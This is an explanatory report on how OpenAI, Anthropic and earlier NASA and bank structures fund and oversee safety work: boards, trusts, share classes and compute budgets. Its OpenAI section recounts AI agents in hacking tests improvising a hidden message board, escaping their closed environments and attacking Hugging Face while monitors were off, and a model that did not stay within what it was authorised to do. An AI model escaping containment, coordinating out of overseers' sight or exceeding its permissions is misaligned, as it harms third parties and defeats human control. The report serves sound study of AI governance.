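Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial links to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a firm that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that are OpenAI customers. These ties need not make the directors careless, since a bank has good reason to want an AI agent that follows instructions.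 But a customer also benefits from getting a better model sooner, and bears little of the harm if the model is used to attack someone else.

The committee's members work part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. A committee without staff is much like the ill-informed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, because the engineers who can explain an AI model's risks work for the executives who want to release it.

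Christiano brings expertise to the committee and is unlikely to approve everything. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, figures he called subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development among the things a developer could do. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members and the company's leaders took the problem.

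The coalition's lawyers are campaigners who interpret OpenAI's silences unfavourably, but Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, encouraged them. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On other occasions, its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays, and he said it had met no pushback. He did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge how long the delays lasted or what the company did with the time.

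### The Foundation's $25 billion

The Foundation could pay for safety research without going through OpenAI's executives. When the restructuring closed, it pledged $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not said when the Foundation would spend the money. The pledge does not divide the sum between the two causes, so it does not show how much will go to safety research outside the company.

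Even a separate figure for AI resilience would probably overstate the amount for safety research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and Pachocki have described resilience as the organisations, systems and people that could help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. They compared it to the better roads and seat-belt laws that made driving safer. That could include research into whether a model deceives its users, but also much else, such as helping hospitals defend their computers against attack.

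In March 2026, the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and support for communities. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience work. If the four areas received equal amounts, which the Foundation has not promised, resilience would get $250 million. At $1 million per researcher, the rate used earlier for safety staff, that would pay for 250 people, about two-thirds as many as Glass.ai counted at four developers.

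The Foundation could afford to spend more. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, and $1 billion is about 0.5 per cent of that. A private foundation would have to pay out 5 per cent, or about $10 billion. But most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so to spend on that scale it would have to sell some of them or borrow against them. Selling shares would give other shareholders more weight in a vote to remove directors.

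Grants also cannot fully replace a safety team inside the company. An outside laboratory can hire people and rent chips, but it needs OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased model or monitor one during training. Taylor testified that the Foundation had no staff doing safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". On that view, the company's executives still have to find chips for safety research, despite the Foundation's wealth.

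The Foundation also has some financial reason to favour fast growth. It will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee's release decisions, since the shares would be worth a great deal to the charity it serves. But a serious accident could ruin the share price, so the incentive does not always favour speed.

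### Credits, products and long-term research

Meanwhile, the company's executives were dividing too few chips among its projects. The shortage led to Tworek's departure and the complaints about compute credits in early 2026. Chen, the chief research officer, responded that foundational research still received most of the company's compute.

Chen and his critics may have been counting different work as foundational. Research into better ways to train a large language model can be foundational even if the result goes into ChatGPT. But a researcher who believes that progress requires a different kind of model would still find little compute for it. Without a breakdown by project, outsiders cannot tell how much of Chen's majority went to work that might not improve the next product.

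In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman ranked two uses of AI above all others: a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems for people. He said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two. The company had already shut down its work on generating video.

Brockman was ranking products, so safety research could be missing from his list without being a low priority for him. But when a company doesn't have enough compute for its top two products, every extra chip used for a safety experiment delays something its president considers essential.

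The committee had no clear reason to intervene in the dispute over Tworek's project, because the project was capability research. It might have had a reason if the compute shortage had stopped a safety experiment, but the agreements gave researchers no right to appeal to the committee when they were refused compute for one.

### The Preparedness team and the attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which worked on the dangers of its most capable models. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. *OpenAI Report Card* dates the breakup to just before the attack on Hugging Face that July, and counts Preparedness as the fourth safety-focused team disbanded in about two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. A few days before the attack, the head of safety systems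 also announced that he was leaving.

As with Superalignment, some of the work may have continued in other teams. It is unclear whether the committee reviewed the change. Its authority covers safety "processes and practices", and OpenAI could argue that this does not include how it organises its teams. But a framework for testing models is of little use without people who have the time and compute to apply it.

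The attack began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could break into computer systems. The company ran large numbers of AI agents in closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. From 12 May, agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Staff noticed the board but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

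The agents then escaped again. About 700 of some 1,200 helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private files. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

OpenAI had monitors that could read the reasoning agents write down as they work, but it acknowledged that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Such monitors use compute, but there is no public evidence that a shortage of chips was the reason. OpenAI may have overlooked them or believed that the closed environment was protection enough. People well below the board made several of the most important decisions, including whether to stop the tests in June and when to restart them in July. A committee that meets occasionally can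 affect decisions like these only if it has set rules in advance or if someone tells it what is happening.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether it had any part in the decisions before the attack. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he also said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested these claims yet. They do not depend on how much OpenAI spent on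 safety research, and a larger research budget would not have helped if nobody had switched on the monitors.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

Within weeks, OpenAI's executives gave safety work more time and compute than the company's earlier safety teams had obtained by asking. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The company required its strictest security for all work on the model and paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met the new standard. Axios reported that one type of training, meant to prepare the latest models for release, stopped for two weeks. The company's largest training run resumed on 28 August.

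OpenAI also began to monitor its agents much more closely, which added about 20 per cent to the compute it needed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to pause.

The 20 per cent figure matches the share of compute that OpenAI promised in 2023, but it is a percentage of the compute being monitored, not of the company's total. If agents use 100 hours of chip time and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes 20 of 120 hours, or about 17 per cent. If only half of those 100 hours need monitoring, it adds 10 hours and takes 10 of 110, or about 9 per cent of the total. The 2023 promise was also for research on future systems, whereas monitoring covers the systems that OpenAI already has.

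The cost will probably grow with the use of agents. On 6 September, OpenAI reported that its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The same day, Pachocki, the chief scientist, argued that no developer should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). He is one of the few people with real authority over OpenAI's compute, so he could have moved some of it to safety research without waiting for other developers. But he was calling for all developers to slow down, and one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that does not.

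OpenAI stopped work again later in September, pausing the training and testing of its most capable models to improve safety and security. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI later said that the pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it often made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed similar standards. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

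These decisions are strong evidence that executives can act quickly when they want to. They did not need a shareholder vote or a new charter to stop a training run, and a committee of part-time directors might have taken weeks to learn enough to order the stop. The executives also accepted product delays while the company was planning to sell shares to the public.

The same events support the opposite case. The monitoring came after the agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI had known of some warning signs for two months. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before resigning, argued in The Atlantic that the company fixes safety problems only as they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He thought it should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build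 in extra layers of protection beforehand. A budget that rises after an accident is also likely to fall as people forget the accident.

Most of the new effort went into securing and monitoring existing models. OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" so it could step in sooner when agents misbehave. The attack showed how badly the company needed this work. But a safety researcher with an idea that might take five years would still have to persuade the same executives, who now also had to pay for more monitoring.

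Outside evaluators will be able to check some of this work. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding its successes. Goodfire will study models while they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. ITPro's list of these tasks does not include checking how OpenAI divides its compute, but an evaluator with this much access might notice if a safety team could not run its experiments.

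### The committee's part in the pauses

The committee very probably approved the release of Astra in early September. It has the final say on such releases, according to Sizov's (2026) *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

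The committee's role in the pauses in training is less clear. Its approval right covers safety in the development of models as well as their release, so it may have had the authority to order a pause. OpenAI has described the September pause as the company's own decision. The directors could have asked for it privately, approved it, or only heard about it from Altman, who sits on both boards.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret. The committee may have refused to approve the model. Executives may instead have withdrawn it because they expected a refusal, in which case the committee influenced the decision without having to act. Or they may have decided that the model was too risky and would have shelved it even without a committee. Kolter's testimony in May makes the first two possibilities believable, since executives knew from experience that the committee would delay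 a model.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on its mission when the committee had delayed a release or demanded safeguards, and what staff and funds the committee had. The answers would show whether the committee can judge a model independently, but executives would still set the safety research budget. The California memorandum requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it would not require notice if OpenAI halved the compute for safety research.

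## Anthropic: seven founders, a trust and public shareholders

At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses most of the directors, while the founders control most shareholder decisions. Executives allocate the compute, as they do at OpenAI, but several of them are also founders. This means some of the people who set the safety research budget also help choose the directors who could overrule them.

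Seven people left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the following year. One of them, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela is the president and chairs the board. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The founders had no extra votes until the company prepared for the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

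### Five classes of shares

Anthropic described the new arrangement in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also names the New York Times as a model. One family holds most of the shares that elect the majority of the newspaper's directors. Anthropic has five classes of shares, which differ in their votes and in whether they carry a claim on profits (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

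| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, the founders' joint company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
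| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters, with some legal exceptions | Yes |

Each of the seven founders, including Dario Amodei, has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share. Any four founders can therefore decide a general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

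Class F also differs from usual super-voting shares because its percentage of the vote is fixed. Zuckerberg's majority at Meta comes from shares he owns, so it can shrink if he sells many of them or if Meta issues a lot of new ones. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each existing Class A share would have half as much voting power, but Class F would still carry 50.1 per cent of the votes. The founders also own Class A shares, so when they agree, they have somewhat more than 50.1 per cent. Financial Express lists more than 240 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options and other shares they may not yet fully own.

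### Who can overrule a decision about compute

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, is its chief compute officer. If he or another executive refuses to give a safety team the chips it wants, Dario Amodei can overrule them. If Amodei agrees with the refusal, only the board can reverse it directly.

The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats. The holders of Class F and Class A shares together elect the other three directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Two of these are Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the company had yet to name the third when it drafted the prospectus. Since Class F has a majority of the votes, the founders can fill all three seats. They gain one of these seats from a class of investors, who chose that director before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

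The four directors chosen by the Trust can outvote the other three if the four vote together. They could order the executives to give the safety team its chips, set a minimum for safety research, or dismiss Amodei as chief executive. They could do any of this without the founders' permission.

But they would need all four votes, and the Trust had left one of its seats vacant in October 2026. With six directors, the board could split three to three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei could have had the deciding vote on a challenge to his own budget. Anthropic may have changed that rule before the listing, since loops expected it to amend the charter again. The Trust can avoid the problem by keeping its seats filled.

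The trustees cannot give the safety team any chips themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They can advise the company and replace directors who refuse to act. To restore a safety budget, they might have to find new directors, appoint them and wait for them to win a vote. That would be a slow way to settle a dispute about one quarter's compute, but the threat of it could affect how much compute safety research gets over several years.

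Public shareholders have much less power. They cannot remove the Trust's directors or outvote the founders on the other three seats. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they cannot swing a director election "regardless of how they vote". They can sell their shares, and those who hold enough can sue over how the directors balance their duties, but a suit would probably have little chance of changing how compute is divided.

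### How the founders can overrule the Trust

Anthropic has always allowed that the Trust might work badly. When it announced the Trust in 2023, it called the arrangement experimental and said that large enough majorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The charter in force in October 2026 contained no such power, loops found, so the rule was presumably in the Trust's governing agreement, which is not public. The charter did allow the Trust's share to be converted into an ordinary one, but only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several classes of shares.

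The prospectus gives employees a part in overruling the Trust. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders to do so if the employees support them. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged twice as many shares as another would have roughly twice the say.

This rule gives more influence to people who have given up some of their own wealth and who may care more than most about the company's stated mission. Employees also know more than trustees do about how the company works. But they have managers to please, and a higher share price increases the value of their gifts to charity as well as the shares they keep. They might side with the founders even when the Trust is right about safety.

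If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders could ask employees to help them override the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, staff had no vote on the board's decision to dismiss Altman, so they threatened to resign. Anthropic's staff could do the same, but they now also have a formal role. After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. That answer would reassure an investor who feared sudden upheaval, but less so someone who wants the directors to be able to dismiss a chief executive over safety.

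### When founders disagree or leave

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the prospectus generally provides for Class F votes to be split in the same proportions as Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and split three against three on a proposal that 70 per cent of Class A votes support. Seventy per cent of Class F votes would then also support it, and it would pass with 70 per cent overall. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to Class A shareholders, including the founders themselves.

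The Straits Times reports that a founder loses their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". A founder dismissed as an executive without cause might therefore keep a vote. The special share begins to lapse when only two founders or their successors remain, and a transition period follows. When three remain, any two could form a majority and control 50.1 per cent of the votes.

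The employees' Class E shares expire with Class F. According to KSL, the board will then split into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the directors will come up for election each year, so shareholders who want to change the company's direction will have to wait longer. This should protect long research projects from a sudden change of owners, but it will also protect directors who neglect safety.

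Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The trustees would then choose most of the directors, and no group of founders could vote to overrule them. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's share disappears or comes under the control of someone with no commitment to the mission. The company says its directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions. Those provisions leave a lot to the directors' judgment, so they would be a weak substitute for trustees who cared about safety.

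### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The Trust elected both, and neither is an Anthropic executive.

KSL names the committee's members but does not mention any power over compute, staff or releases. Anthropic's directors could give their committee the right to approve the safety research budget, or to stop a release as OpenAI's committee can. A later majority could revoke either right unless the charter protected it.

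Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company spends years on research that often fails, and must test a product before regulators will let it sell it. He is probably used to paying for work that delays revenue. But he also runs a very large company, and neither he nor Liddell made his career in AI research. Like the members of OpenAI's committee, they would depend heavily on explanations from people who work for the executives.

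### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links a model's safeguards to the dangers the company finds when testing it. The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would need more protection than one that could not.

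Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for training or release to go ahead, and they shared their decision with the board and the Trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The officer also had to make sure the policy had enough resources, which gave one named person some responsibility for part of the safety research budget, though without a fixed amount of compute.

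The officer was Jared Kaplan, a founder and Anthropic's chief scientist. A founder in that post has the seniority to obtain chips and does not need to fear shareholders. But Kaplan also helped lead the research that the policy might have stopped. The board and the Trust mainly learned of release decisions from him and Amodei, and neither body had to approve them.

Critics say Anthropic has changed some of the policy's commitments before they became inconvenient to keep. In 2023, it promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protection, after evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then, the policy had general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its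 Safety Commitments*.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and it pointed to its published history of changes. A company should be able to correct rules it wrote before it understood the technology well. Still, these changes show that a commitment in the policy lasts only as long as the company's leaders and directors want to keep it.

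Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a larger change by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

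A serious argument for this change is that if Anthropic stops, a less careful developer may build the same dangerous model a few months later and do less to make it safe. But the old pledge gave executives a commercial reason to fund safeguards early, since unfinished safeguards could stop the next model. Under version 3, that reason is weaker when a competitor is close behind, which is when executives are most tempted to move staff and chips to capability research.

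### More staff and a later training run

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic moved staff to safety work and delayed its next large training run. In August, it reportedly reassigned about 150 product engineers. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that more than 100 further employees, including some senior technical leaders, would move to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said the company had already moved "dozens" of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. These do not sound like the product engineers reassigned in August, so he may have been describing a separate move.

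Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2 per cent of its staff. They are a much larger addition to the safety staff, which Glass.ai put at 119 earlier in the year, though Anthropic disputed that figure. Although the group is small, its members' old teams will feel the loss because senior people are hard to replace.

It is less clear how much of their time will go to safety research. Part of the new effort protects Anthropic's models and methods from theft. The company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work matters for safety because stolen models could do a great deal of harm. But it also protects trade secrets, so a company that cared only about profit would do much of it too.

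Amodei also announced that Anthropic would start pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model in January instead of November. He said that the delay of at least six weeks would leave time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is about half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

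The delay gives safety staff more time but not necessarily more compute. Anthropic could use the chips for safety experiments in the meantime, or to serve customers and run smaller capability projects.

Under another of Amodei's measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research from the first day. For those two weeks, safety researchers will not have to compete with capability researchers for use of the company's best model. This gives safety research a small reserved budget, although Amodei calls the measure an experiment and the company can end it.

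Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a highly critical blog post, points out that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are ready, and it also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Amodei suggested that an outside evaluator could judge what counts, but he did not say that anyone would check or publicly report the company's compliance.

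Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had chosen to postpone training a new base model for more than a month, and it listed the delay among the risks to its business. Since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, but notes that new products still arrived on time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated two other models on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

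Neither KTVU nor Mathur mentions a decision by the board or the Trust. The directors presumably knew of the delay by 26 October, because a majority of them had to sign the prospectus. They may have discussed it earlier, or asked for it, but on the public record the company made the decision and its chief executive announced it.

Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of 30 November. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not see the delay as harmful to the company, but there are other explanations. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic's shares to its global indexes that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy them. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month. One day's price change is not enough to separate these effects or to show how investors would react to a much longer delay.

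### The case for the founders

The best argument for leaving control with the founders is that they have sometimes given up money for safety. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had not built models that generate images and video, despite their commercial appeal, so that it could use the compute for its "research and safety priorities". Developers have rarely said publicly that they passed up a product to free compute for safety. But Anthropic's phrase also covers research unrelated to safety, so the decision may have helped capability teams more than safety teams.

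Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei said the company probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result. If so, it gave up far more than it did with the six-week delay.

Class F makes such choices easier to defend. Anthropic's founders need not fear for their jobs if they miss the kind of quarterly target that tempts other executives to cut research, as long as they and the Trust's directors agree. Anthropic also warns shareholders in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. Investors who bought shares after reading this have less reason to complain when it happens.

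The seven founders also check one another to some extent. Dario Amodei needs at least three other founders to agree with him, whereas Zuckerberg can use his votes without asking anyone. All seven have stayed for more than five years, which suggests that they work well together, but people who agree this much may be slow to challenge one another.

They have also pledged 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares to charitable causes, which reduces their personal loss if a safety delay lowers the share price. If a founder's shares were worth $10 billion and the price fell by 10 per cent, the founder would lose $200 million and the charities $800 million, instead of the founder losing the full $1 billion. But a founder who cares a lot about those charities may be almost as reluctant to see the price fall as one who had made no pledge.

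### The case against the founders

The founders also run the business that safety research can slow down. Brown manages its compute, Kaplan leads its science, and the Amodeis run the company. When a safety team asks for chips, the founders have to weigh its request against the products they want to sell and the models they want to build. The Class F share, which protects the founders from investors, does not stop them from putting those products and models ahead of the safety team's request.

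The prospectus makes this conflict harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that about 80 per cent of the increase probably came from the company's own use of AI.

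If those estimates are right, a chip used to speed up AI research may help produce a better model, which then speeds up the research again. Using that chip for a safety experiment means giving up this possible gain. Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". This is partly true, since faster AI researchers could also do safety research, and some safety work improves the product. But the argument is little help to a safety team that needs chips for an experiment that will not improve any product.

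Protection from shareholders can also remove pressure to improve safety. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the issue at Meta's annual meetings, and the company had resisted them. Zuckerberg's voting control made that resistance easier. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to spend more on safety research would face the same difficulty if the founders disagreed.

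Amodei says he does not expect people simply to trust companies like his. In his November essay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and called for legislation and outside evaluators. He also defended Anthropic's record, saying the company had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission. He argued that its example spreads because applicants tell other developers which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, making those developers more interested in the same practices.

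Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this influence is real but thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. A company that encourages better practices while competing to build more powerful AI also pushes other developers to go faster. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to recognise that point and act on it. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has gone further and declared that Anthropic is not a safe developer.

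### Doubts about the Trust

The Trust is supposed to exercise judgment independently of the founders. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither the founders nor the investors can ordinarily choose them. Anthropic warns shareholders in its prospectus that the Trust's interests may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That separation from shareholders' interests is an advantage for a body meant to protect the public.

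Critics doubt that the trustees would use this independence against the founders. The founders and employees together can overrule them, and outsiders cannot read the agreement that governs the Trust. Trustees who choose their own successors can resist pressure, but they may keep choosing people with similar views.

Anthropic has slightly weakened one other safeguard, the independence of the committee that nominates directors. The Trust's power to elect most directors makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the committee does not have to be fully independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, to the committee. She can therefore help shape the list of candidates, though the Trust still decides whom to elect to its own seats.

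The trustees' expertise is another concern. Anthropic wants five trustees with knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the Trust's chair, is a leader in global health, Ben Bernanke once ran the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine is an expert on national security. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

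That background could help the trustees in some disputes. Bernanke has dealt with banks whose failure would have harmed millions of people who did not own them, and Fontaine can judge what might happen if a foreign government stole a powerful model. People with this experience can recognise an evasive answer from a chief executive. But they would not know from it whether safety research needs 6 or 12 per cent of the research compute. The Trust could gain some of this knowledge without changing any rules by choosing an experienced safety researcher for its next vacancy on the board.

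## NASA and banks: safety staff funded separately from the managers they check

At AI developers, safety researchers get their chips and staff from executives who also have products to release. NASA and large American banks had a similar arrangement, and both came under pressure to change it. In 2003, an accident investigation board told NASA to fund safety engineering separately from the space shuttle programme. Banks appointed chief risk officers, some of whom reported to the board of directors instead of the chief executive.

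### How the shuttle programme paid for its own safety checks

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

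Part of the trouble was how NASA paid for safety work. Its field centres, such as the Johnson Space Center in Houston, employed safety staff, and programmes such as the shuttle bought their services. A programme short of money could buy less safety work, and a safety engineer who held up a launch was delaying a programme that paid for the engineer's work. The Board objected that programmes sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

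The shuttle's programme manager was responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety, and had a safety staff of one. A division chief at Johnson Space Center advised him on safety but also represented the centre and NASA headquarters. The same chief ran a safety review before each launch, so he was partly assessing his own work.

For decades, NASA had received warnings about how it funded its safety staff. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made it create separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. The commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 called for an independent safety office with its own workforce and direct authority. NASA created an office at headquarters but did not give its head direct authority, and programmes and centres still funded safety work across the agency. In 1990, Congress's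 auditors recommended central funding and reported that most of NASA's safety managers thought it would ensure their independence. NASA had still not introduced central funding when the shuttle Columbia was lost.

### Schedule, money and the foam

The shuttle's budget and workforce fell by 40 per cent in the 1990s, according to Warwick, who reported on the Board's findings for FlightGlobal. NASA also cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. In 2000, it presented Congress with a programme of safety upgrades to keep the shuttle flying until at least 2012, then rejected or postponed nearly all of them. Meanwhile, managers were under pressure to launch parts of the International Space Station on time.

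Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After a large piece struck a booster rocket on a flight in 2002, they approved the next launch largely by repeating earlier assessments. While Columbia was in orbit on its last flight, the manager who chaired the team overseeing the flight looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

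Engineers worried that foam had damaged Columbia's wing asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused because nobody had shown that the foam threatened the flight, although the engineers needed the pictures to show it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA had the burden of proof backwards, and that managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe. OpenAI's researchers described a similar problem getting evidence, because they received too few computing credits to find out whether an idea worked.

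Safety staff sat on the teams that discussed the foam but said little. They could not do detailed analyses of their own, so they had to either approve the engineers' work or argue with people who usually knew more. They were much like the ill-informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

A separate budget might have helped before the flight. The Board tested how well the wing's front panels could withstand foam, and said NASA's safety experts would have had the authority to do the same with a strong safety culture at the agency. But a shortage of money does not explain why managers refused the pictures. They had already decided the foam was harmless, and safety staff with their own budget would still have needed those managers to listen.

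### A technical authority without a launch schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. It would set the technical standards, decide which events counted as abnormal, and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

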